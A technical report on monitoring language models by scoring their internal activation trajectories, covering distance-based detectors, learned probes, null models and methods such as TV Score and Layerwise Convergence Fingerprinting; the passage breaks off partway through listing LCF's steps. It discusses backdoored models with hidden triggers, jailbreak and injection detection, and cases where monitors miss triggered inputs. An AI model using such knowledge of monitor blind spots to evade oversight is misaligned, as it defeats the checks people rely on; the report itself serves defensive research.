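# Detecting anomalous activation trajectories in language models with learned probes and null baselines

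## What an activation trajectory is and what makes one anomalous

Anomaly detection on activation trajectories monitors a language model's internal computation. Software records the numbers the model computes while processing a text, compares the way they change with the pattern on ordinary inputs, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Developers want such alarms for problems that are hard to spot in the text itself, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training, a prompt written to get around safety training, or an instruction buried in a document that the model has to summarise. Some detectors only measure how far a new input lies from a set of normal ones. Others use a learned probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of normal and anomalous inputs. The main open question is whether such a probe stays reliable when the normal inputs themselves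 vary, for instance from English to French or from small talk to code. Much of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints on open models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from the current token and the tokens before it and adds the result to the vector. The numbers change from layer to layer, but their count stays the same. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and the vector for one token at one layer a hidden state or activation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write this vector as $h_l^t$, for token $t$ at layer $l$, in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in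 Mathematical Reasoning*. A detector can follow these vectors across layers for one token or across tokens at one layer.

Take the path across layers first. The open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, follow the last token of the prompt from the vector that enters the first layer to the output of the last one. That gives 33 points and 32 steps between them:

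$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

The last token of the prompt is a sensible choice because each token's activations can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Its trajectory is also complete before the model starts its reply, so an alarm can still stop the reply.

Other authors use "trajectory" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues average the hidden states over all $T$ tokens of the model's answer, $y_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_l^t$, and follow that average from layer to layer, which requires a finished answer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) turns each hidden state into a provisional prediction with a "lens", which decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Its trajectory is the log-probability of each answer option at each layer. A result for one kind of trajectory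 may not hold for the others.

The path across tokens stays at one layer. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) works mainly at layer 6 of a 12-layer model. It fits a straight line through the hidden states of a few consecutive words (three worked best), extends the line to the next word, and measures the distance between this prediction and the actual hidden state.

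The points of a trajectory can also lie further apart, with one per turn of a conversation. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) feeds the model the whole conversation up to each user turn and keeps the last token's hidden state at a single layer. For Gemma 3 27B this is layer 32, where the state has 5,376 numbers, and for Llama 3.1 70B it is layer 40, where the state has 8,192. The drift at turn $t$ is the change since the previous turn, $\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$, and the cumulative drift is the sum of the lengths of these changes. If a hidden state had only two numbers and moved from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (3, 0), the two drifts would have lengths 5 and 4. The cumulative drift would be 9, although the end is only 3 from the start. Cumulative drift can never fall, so it tends to grow with the number of turns, whatever the conversation is about.

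The terminology is not settled. *NeuroFilter* (2026) divides the change between turns by the time step and calls the result "activation velocity", while Min and colleagues use "representation velocity" for the change between layers.

### Unusual inputs, unusual processing and harmful behaviour

An input can differ from the reference set (the normal inputs used to calibrate the detector), the model can process an input in an unusual way, and the model can do something harmful. Any of these can happen without the other two, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to misbehave.

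An input unlike the reference set is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, specifies that OOD in this setting means different from the deployment reference, not absent from the model's training data. A question in French is OOD for a detector calibrated on English questions, even though the model may have trained on a great deal of French. The model can still process the question largely as usual. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's summary, when they asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model translated the result into the language of the question. A detector that compares whole hidden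 states could still raise an alarm at the French version, though the answer is harmless, because not everything in those states is shared across languages.

A garden-path sentence such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" can be unusual only in how it is processed, since it is harmless and could appear in any reference set of English prose. The last word forces a reader to reparse the whole sentence. *Trajectory Dynamics* uses this kind of word as its example of when a hidden state lands far from its extrapolated position.

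Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately created a related case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and they scored their detectors separately on those questions, where the process is unusual but the answer is correct. This doesn't completely isolate the change in process, because the name in the prompt changes too.

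Min and colleagues found a case of harmful behaviour without an anomaly. They trained backdoors into several models so that a hidden trigger would produce bad replies, but one Llama-3 model also gave such replies to clean inputs. The bad replies had become part of the model's ordinary processing, so a detector calibrated on that model included them in its baseline, and 77% of the triggered inputs passed. One Qwen2.5-14B model failed in the same way. Min and colleagues exclude both models from their headline averages. Including the failed Llama-3 model raises the mean share of attacks that pass on Llama-3 from 4.2% to 9.4%. The exclusion is fair if the aim is to test detection of dormant backdoors, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't know beforehand whether any backdoor in it is dormant.

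### From OOD detection to mechanistic anomaly detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection began when researchers noticed that classifiers assign confident labels to inputs outside all their categories, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs may label a frog as a dog with high confidence. OOD detection adds a check that rejects unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives medical diagnosis as a use, where a system without this check will classify an unknown disease as a known one.

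However, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. In one example, brightening test photographs lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the brightened photographs count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also miss every error on familiar-looking pictures. Checking for familiarity cannot reveal some causes of these errors. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that fails to learn a particular traffic sign because of the training settings its developers chose.

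Early out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for text-generating models used either the input or the output representation. Wang and colleagues used the whole trajectory between them because, in mathematics, answers to very different problems consist of the same digits and symbols. The final representations of these answers are therefore close together, and whatever distinguishes them has to appear earlier in the trajectory.

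A separate line of work in AI safety focused on processing from the start. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which someone trains a model to predict what cameras will show and then selects plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans produce good footage by tampering with the cameras, and the footage alone doesn't reveal which. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed an approach to this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge").

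His example is a diamond in a vault. We start with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. We then look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a stable image on that set. For a simulation-like model, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off an object that hasn't moved. When the model again predicts a diamond on camera in a new situation, we check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies.

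In the general version, $f(x)$ is a number computed from the model's output, with mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on the trusted set. Christiano notes that a model might handle an innocuous input anomalously, or an outlier normally.

Christiano's original post had no adequate definition of an explanation, and Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a later list of experiments, says there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism either. The original post also raised the problem that a detector may flag harmless behaviour because it is new. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be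 safe, and the detector may flag it as it would tampering. Christiano sketched a possible solution that adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence succeeds, the diamond's safety explains both sensors' readings, whereas a thief has to fake each one. He described the idea as mostly on the back burner.

The link between anomalies and bad behaviour was still a core problem in 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed Mark Xu about the research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview of the Center's work, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

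Trajectory detectors check whether a new input's activations resemble those from a trusted set of inputs, without explaining the model's behavior on that set or testing whether the same explanation holds for the new input. This takes little enough compute to run on real models today. However, a hidden state reflects the content of the input as well as what the model does with it, so either a new topic or a new mechanism can make the trajectory unusual.

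### Scores and error rates

A distance score needs only normal inputs. It measures how far each new input departs from a reference set of normal inputs, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales a deviation by the reference set's spread in that direction. Min and colleagues use 200 clean examples. A learned probe also needs labelled anomalies. Kulkarni trains one on conversation turns labelled benign, pivoting (the attacker has begun to steer) or adversarial. The labels let the probe learn which differences matter, but it will also learn any accidental difference between the groups, such as length.

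The detector gives each input a score, and a higher score should mean a more anomalous input. Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five anomalous ones score 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with a tie counting as half. The anomaly with score 4 outscores three normal inputs, those with 6 and 7 outscore four each, the one with 8 outscores four and ties with one, and the one with 9 outscores all five. The total is 20.5 out of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82, compared with 0.5 for chance. If the detector's sign were reversed, the AUROC would be 0.18. The scores would separate the groups just as well, but someone reviewing inputs from the highest score down would mostly see normal ones first.

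The operator also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do.

| Alarm if the score exceeds | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% (5 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| 5.5 | 80% (4 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
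| 8.5 | 20% (1 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |

All three rows describe the same detector with the same AUROC, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. The actual false positive rate can also differ from the operator's target. Min and colleagues set their threshold so that 10% of clean calibration inputs would exceed it, but in their backdoor tests the average rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. The rate also depends on whether one counts turns or whole conversations. Kulkarni flags a conversation if any single turn crosses the threshold, so a long harmless conversation is more likely to cause a false alarm than a short one.

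### Two meanings of "null"

"Null" can refer to two different things here. One is a null model, a statistical description of activations when nothing is wrong, fitted on the reference set. Min and colleagues' null model includes the mean and standard deviation of every number in every step between layers, and how the layers' scores vary together. A poor null model causes false alarms, or misses anomalies because it treats too wide a range of activations as normal.

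A control baseline is a detector or measurement that should find nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* searches each layer it examines for 16 directions that strongly affect the decoded prediction, then repeats the measurement on randomly drawn directions as a control. Saghir uses text length as a control. After matching toxic and non-toxic comments by length, he checked how well length alone could still distinguish them, and its AUROC was close to chance. If it had been well away from chance, length could have explained the trajectory score's result on those comments.

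## Modelling normal activations from a reference set

The null model behind a distance score usually consists of an average and a measure of how activations spread around it. The calculation is the same whether the vector is a hidden state or the change between two layers or two conversation turns.

### Distance in units of normal spread

Suppose the vector has only one number, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the reference set. We can score a new value $x$ by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, $|x-\mu|/\sigma$. If the vector has several numbers that vary independently, we can square their scores and add them.

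Activations don't vary independently, so we first need to rotate the axes. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how each pair of numbers varies together on the reference set. Its eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are perpendicular directions along which the reference data are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. Adding up the squared scores along these directions gives

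$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The square root, $D(x)$, is the Mahalanobis distance. The same formula follows from fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve in $d$ dimensions) to the reference set. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the negative log-probability of $x$ under that Gaussian as $\frac{1}{2}D^2(x)$ plus a constant. Sorting inputs by distance therefore sorts them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

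If a two-dimensional reference set has mean (0, 0), variance 1 along the first axis and variance 0.01 along the second, its standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. Measured in standard deviations, a new input at (1, 0) has distance 1 from the mean, which is unremarkable. An input at (0, 1) has the same Euclidean distance from the mean but is 10 standard deviations away. Small errors in estimating a small variance can also change the distance a lot. If we had estimated the second variance as 0.0025 instead of 0.01, the input at (0, 1) would be 20 standard deviations away.

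With thousands of dimensions, normal variation in the total distance can hide a strong deviation in one direction. If normal activations were exactly Gaussian and we knew their mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input in 4,096 dimensions would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. An anomaly five standard deviations out in a single direction adds only about 25 to the squared distance.

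The directions that carry the useful signal differ between models. In a preprint on image models, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the score using only the widest or only the narrowest directions of the reference data. Some models needed only a few wide directions, while others needed most of them. For one vision transformer, the best detection came mainly from narrow directions, so a rule such as "keep the 100 widest directions" would discard most of the useful signal.

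### Two hundred inputs in 4,096 dimensions

A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 200 reference inputs supply only 819,200 numbers to estimate them from. The 200 points also vary in at most 199 directions around their mean, just as two points in a plane vary only along the line through them. In at least 3,897 other directions the estimated variance is exactly zero, so the distance formula divides by zero. Any new point that differs from the mean in one of those directions would be infinitely many standard deviations away.

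With more examples than dimensions, none of the estimated variances need be zero, but they can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we have 8,192 independent Gaussian examples, two per dimension. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Along the most underestimated direction, a normal input's deviation looks 3.4 times as large as it is.

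Li and colleagues measured how much data the full matrix needs. They fitted one Gaussian per layer to the token activations of three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768-dimensional activations) and tested whether ungrammatical sentences scored as less probable than their grammatical counterparts. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 reference sentences, which is roughly 15,000 tokens, or 20 per dimension. At the same ratio, 4,096 dimensions would require about 80,000 tokens. That is easy to collect if every token counts as an example, but a detector that uses only the last token of each prompt would need about 80,000 prompts.

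With a small reference set, the usual way out is to assume something about the covariance.

The simplest assumption is that the numbers don't vary together. The covariance is then diagonal, with only 4,096 variances to estimate, and 200 Gaussian examples estimate each of them to within about 10%. Min and colleagues' Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting uses a diagonal covariance for each step between layers. But a diagonal covariance ignores correlations. If we rotate the two-dimensional example by 45 degrees, the narrow direction runs diagonally, both coordinates have variance 0.505, and their correlation is 0.98. A deviation of length 1 then gets a distance of 1.41 along either the wide or the narrow direction, instead of 1 and 10. A diagonal covariance therefore misses an input that breaks a strict relationship between two numbers while each number stays in its normal range.

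Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, mixes the estimated covariance $S$ with one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $m$ is the average variance across directions, and a formula sets the weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1 to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. With $\rho = 0.1$, the variances of 1 and 0.01 in our example become 0.95 and 0.06, and the distances become 1.03 and 4.1. Shrinkage prevents division by zero and reduces false alarms caused by underestimated variances, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to deviations in directions whose true variance is small.

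With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, shrinkage gives all 3,897 unobserved directions the same variance, $\rho m$, because the reference set contains no information about which of them have higher variance. $\rho$ is also chosen to minimise the error in the covariance matrix, but the distance uses the inverse of that matrix, so the choice is not tailored to detection.

### Dividing out the length

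Feature normalisation changes the activations instead of the covariance. It divides each activation by its length, so that only the direction remains. The standard detector for image classifiers fits one mean per class and a single covariance for all classes, which assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same spread. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from such a Gaussian have about the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, ICML 2025) justifies normalisation by showing that activation lengths in several image models vary much more than this, both within and between classes.

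The distance therefore partly measures the length of the activation vector. In the SwinV2-B model, images with short activation vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were normal. This also explains why the detector sometimes misses plain black or single-colour images, which produce short activation vectors.

Müller and Hein set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass, then measure the share of OOD images that also pass. In this report's terms, that share is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%, but they call it the false positive rate because they treat normal images as the positive class. Normalisation reduced the miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over 44 models and five OOD datasets. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Three models got slightly worse, two of them from a training recipe that already produces activations of fairly even length.

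Janiak and colleagues make the strength of normalisation adjustable by dividing each activation $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ removes the length completely. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They choose $\beta$ using only the normal reference set, based on how many directions the neighbours of a typical point spread out in and how quickly the variances within a class fall from the widest direction to the narrowest. On 12 models, the average miss rate was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The gain from tuning is small, but the wide spread of best values suggests that $\beta = 1$ is not a safe default for a new model.

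It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. These image detectors have labelled classes and more than a million reference images, and a monitor for a chat model usually has neither. Normalisation also assumes that length is mostly a nuisance. A drift vector's length is the size of the change, which Kulkarni's cumulative drift adds up, so normalising would remove that signal.

### Subtracting a background model

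Even a well-estimated distance can measure something irrelevant. Li and colleagues found that, in the lower layers of all three of their language models, common words lie near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words at the edge. A detector that uses those layers will therefore give high scores to unusual vocabulary. One remedy is to fit a second model that captures only background properties such as word frequency, and subtract its score from the first.

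Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed this idea for bacterial DNA. They trained a sequence model on known bacteria and hoped it would assign low probability to DNA from unknown ones, but the AUROC was only 0.626. The probability depended heavily on the percentage of G and C letters in a sequence, which varies a lot between bacteria but doesn't reliably separate known from unknown ones.

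Their solution was to train a background model with the same architecture on the same sequences after replacing some letters at random, typically 10–20% of them. This destroys the specific patterns but leaves the general statistics. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model, and a low value suggests an anomaly. If the input consists of independent background and meaningful parts, $x_B$ and $x_S$, each log-probability is the sum of a term for each part. If both models also describe the background equally well, the $x_B$ terms cancel, leaving only the comparison on $x_S$. The 2019 paper reports that the ratio clearly beats the raw likelihood on DNA and images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*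 (2019) objects that the method adds two settings to tune and depends on both models capturing the background equally well. The first objection has some force for a detector of unknown anomalies, because the preferred way to tune the replacement rate uses a small set of OOD examples.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the same subtraction to activations. For each class $k$ of normal inputs, they compute

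$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x) = D_k^2(x) - D_0^2(x)$$

and use the smallest value over all classes as the anomaly score. $D_k^2$ is the squared distance to class $k$, and $D_0^2$ is the squared distance to one Gaussian fitted to all classes together. The likelihood ratio subtracts the log-probability under a model of corrupted inputs, whereas this "relative Mahalanobis distance" subtracts how unusual the input is for the reference set as a whole.

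In one image test, the unfamiliar pictures differed from the normal ones only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance without separating the groups. Subtraction reduced their contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. On a test of detecting user requests outside an assistant's supported tasks, it raised the AUROC for the language model BERT from 0.755 to 0.920. After BERT was fine-tuned on the supported tasks, the AUROC was about 0.98 with or without subtraction.

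Subtraction can also hide real anomalies. In the two-dimensional example, normal inputs have variances 1 and 0.01. If the background data have the same mean and variances 4 and 0.01, the input at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 100 from both, so its relative distance is 0 even though it is ten standard deviations from the mean. The method ignores every direction in which the normal and background data are distributed similarly, which is useful if the direction encodes word frequency but harmful if a backdoor uses it.

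A reference set without classes needs a further change, because the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian would be identical and every score would be zero. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted the background Gaussian to a separate, broader collection of text. For a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, they averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over each document, then fitted one Gaussian to the averages from 10,000 BBC articles and another to those from 10,000 general web pages. They did the same for an English–French translation model with 100,000 sentence pairs from each source. The table shows AUROCs for some of the unfamiliar inputs.

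| Model and unfamiliar input | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser, CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Summariser, chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Translator, the Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Translator, legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The correction helps most where the plain distance is mediocre. On legal text it makes detection worse than chance, with legal sentences looking more normal than the normal test sentences. Ren and colleagues note that the legal text had the greatest single-word overlap with the translator's training data.

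They also trained a simple classifier to tell the BBC articles from the web pages. It reached 0.997 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, well above the relative distance, without seeing any such articles in training. On legal text it reached 0.485, so it didn't solve that case either. These results date from 2022 and come from models that were each trained for one narrow task. A general-purpose chat model handles almost everything on the web, so there is no obvious broader collection to use as its background.

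### Counting extreme activations

The distances above rely on means and covariances, which can describe skewed activations poorly. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, avoid the Gaussian by ranking each activation value against the reference set. With $B$ reference sentences, the empirical p-value of a value $z$ at one position in the activation vector (a node) is

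$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference values} \geq z\}}{1 + B}$$

If 3 of 200 reference values are at least as large as the new one, $p = 4/201 \approx 0.02$. This p-value is low when the new value is unusually large. To detect unusually small values, we count the reference values that are no larger than the new one instead. If the new sentence comes from the same distribution as the reference set, all p-values are about equally likely. In a layer with 4,096 nodes, around 205 would then fall below 0.05 by chance, so a few extreme values are not evidence of an anomaly.

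Rateike and colleagues therefore search for a group of sentences and a group of nodes that together contain too many small p-values. For a group with $N$ p-values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below a cutoff $\alpha$, the score is

$$\frac{|N_\alpha - N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The "Higher Criticism" statistic measures how many more p-values fall below a cutoff than expected, in standard deviations. With ten sentences and ten nodes there are 100 p-values, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ we'd expect 5 below the cutoff. If there are 20, the score is 6.9. The search tries several cutoffs and keeps the highest score.

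Checking every possible group would take too long. For a fixed set of nodes, the algorithm sorts the sentences by their share of small p-values and checks only the top one, the top two and so on. It then fixes the sentences and sorts the nodes in the same way, alternating between the two steps until the score stops rising. This search may miss the best group. Even on normal data, the score is higher than the formula implies, because the search picks the most extreme group it finds and because nodes vary together.

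Each test batch contained 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." On BERT, about 10% of the flagged statements were false, which is no better than picking at random. On OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the method scanned layer 20 for a combination of large and small values. Of the statements this scan flagged, 45% were false, and it caught 61% of all false ones. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics caught 74% of the false statements, but only 33% of those it flagged were false. For a second version of the scan, 16% of the flagged statements were false. For the first version at layer 24, the figure was 69%, but with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points over ten test samples.

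This is decent evidence that OPT's activations carry some information about falsehood, and the scan found it without labelled false statements. The scan is less practical as an alarm, because it needed a batch of statements and most systems have to decide about one input at a time. P-values still depend on the reference set, so a change of topic could skew them too.

### Directions in which normal activations do not vary

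The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variance. *Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) considers the limiting case, using only directions with zero variance. It is a theoretical preprint with no experiments. Unlike the other methods, it compares a changed model, for instance after fine-tuning, with the original.

Let $H$ be a matrix whose rows are the original model's activations at one layer, and let the columns of $V_0$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span its null space, the directions along which all those activations are zero. By definition, $HV_0 = 0$. If $\hat{H}$ holds the changed model's activations, the leakage score is the share of their total squared length that falls in those directions:

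$$\mathrm{SNL} = \frac{\|\hat{H}V_0\|_F^2}{\|\hat{H}\|_F^2}$$

If the original activations all lie on the first axis of a plane and the changed model produces the single activation (1, 0.1), the score is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

Pandey lists six assumptions. The first is that the null space has a definite size, which can be estimated from the data with a numerical cutoff. The second is that the activations change by at most a fixed fraction of their original size. The other four concern a version that updates its estimate of the null space as data arrive. One requires a clear gap between the zero variances and the rest, one requires update steps that shrink suitably, and two cover the noise, which must not have very heavy tails. The alarm thresholds also assume that activations are independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction.

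That last assumption makes the thresholds very loose. If activations spread evenly over all $d$ directions, about $k/d$ of their squared length falls in the null space by chance. With 410 null directions out of 4,096, 1,000 activations and the formula's error setting at 5%, the threshold is just over 10%. An unchanged model on the same inputs would have a leakage of zero, so a model could change a great deal before its leakage exceeded the threshold.

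The first theorem also appears to contain an error. It states that any leakage puts a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Delta H^\top \Delta H$, where $\Delta H = \hat{H} - H$ is the change in the activations, but the inequalities in the proof support this only for the largest eigenvalue. If a model changes along a single null direction, the leakage is positive but the smallest eigenvalue is still zero.

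The same score could flag unusual inputs if we kept the model fixed and put the new inputs' activations in $\hat{H}$. The size of the reference set would then matter even more than it does for the Mahalanobis distance. With 200 reference inputs in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,896 directions look silent only because there are too few examples, and nearly every new input, including normal ones, would have some activation along them.

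## Scoring the path across layers without labels

A Mahalanobis distance describes a single vector, but a trajectory through a 32-layer model contains 33 vectors, so a detector that follows the whole path needs a rule for combining the measurements into one score. TV Score averages how much an answer's distance from normal changes between neighbouring layers. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) scores each step between layers and then checks whether the combination of scores is unusual. Both methods fit their null model only on normal inputs.

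### TV Score

Wang and colleagues presented the Trajectory Volatility Score, or TV Score, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. They designed it for mathematical reasoning. The method starts from $y_l$, the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at layer $l$. At each layer, it fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ to these averages from normal answers. It then computes the new answer's squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and averages the absolute changes between neighbouring layers:

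$$f(y_l) = (y_l-\mu_l)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1}(y_l-\mu_l), \qquad S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|f(y_l)-f(y_{l-1})\big|$$

If an answer's squared distances at four successive points are 2, 10, 3 and 9, the changes are 8, 7 and 6, so the score is their average, 7. If another answer's squared distance is 100 at every point, its score is 0, even though it is far from normal throughout. The pseudocode in the same paper contradicts the formula, because it averages the distances instead of the changes. The two answers would then score 6 and 100, which reverses their order.

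The formula also needs more data than the experiments had. Wang and colleagues used MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems, as their normal data. Each hidden state in Llama2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a full covariance matrix estimated from 600 answers can't be inverted without a correction such as shrinkage.

The argument for using the whole path is that the final representations of mathematical answers overlap, which Wang and colleagues call "pattern collapse". One set of easy arithmetic answers contained only 14 distinct tokens out of 16,136, while a sample of 5,000 tokens from translations contained 1,832 distinct tokens.

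A theorem in the paper states that two answers are more likely to differ in volatility if their trajectories end at the same point. It assumes that hidden states at different layers are independent, but each transformer layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so the states at neighbouring layers are strongly dependent. The proof also appears to contain an error. It reduces the problem to two equations, $Ax = 0$ if the endpoints coincide and $Ax = -c$ if they don't, and relies on the second having more solutions. But the two solution sets are parallel planes of the same size. Even a correct proof would show only that volatilities differ, not that unfamiliar problems have higher volatility.

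The evidence for that direction is empirical and comes from Llama2-7B, where the average hidden state changed little between neighbouring layers until about layer 20. The changes then grew. They shrank again within a few layers for MultiArith but stayed large for other problem sets. Wang and colleagues call this shrinking "early stabilisation" and suggest that the model has largely finished reasoning about familiar problems by then. The measurements don't test this explanation. They also show the raw size of each change, whereas TV Score measures changes in the distance from normal. An answer's hidden state could move a long way between layers and still get a low score if those of normal answers move in the same way.

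Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL on 360 MultiArith problems and kept the other 240 for testing. They used five areas of the harder MATH dataset and five other sets of arithmetic word problems as unfamiliar inputs. The table shows average AUROCs. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Score | Llama2-7B, MATH | Llama2-7B, word problems | GPT2-XL, MATH | GPT2-XL, word problems |
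|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| TV Score with smoothing | 0.933 | 0.570 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| Mahalanobis distance, first layer | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |

TV Score performs much better than the distance at either end of the path. The smoothed version, which uses differences between layers, is much less reliable, even though the table shows its best result over five settings. The averages also obscure a poor result on AddSub. With a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar problems, TV Score on Llama2-7B flags 83% of normal problems for AddSub, compared with 13% to 17% for the other four word-problem sets.

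These are good results for a narrow task. The model had been specialised on the same dataset that served as its reference set, unlike a general chat model. The unfamiliar problems came from other datasets, so they may also differ from MultiArith in superficial ways, such as length. Saghir later controlled for length by retesting TV Score on texts of matched length.

TV Score is also a weak predictor of whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues measured Kendall's rank correlation between the score's ranking of answers and their correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation averaged about 0.16 on Llama2-7B, compared with at most 0.08 for the baselines.

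### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

LCF, which Min and colleagues released as a preprint in April 2026, follows the last token of the prompt, so unlike TV Score it doesn't need a finished answer. The extra computation slows the model by less than 0.1%. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract each hidden state from the next to get the steps $\delta_\ell$.
2. For each of the thousands of numbers in a step, subtract its mean on the clean inputs and divide by its standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score, $s_\ell$.
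3. Convert $s_\ell$ to a z-score, $z_\ell$, by subtracting the average score for that layer on clean inputs and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. This puts all layers on the same scale.
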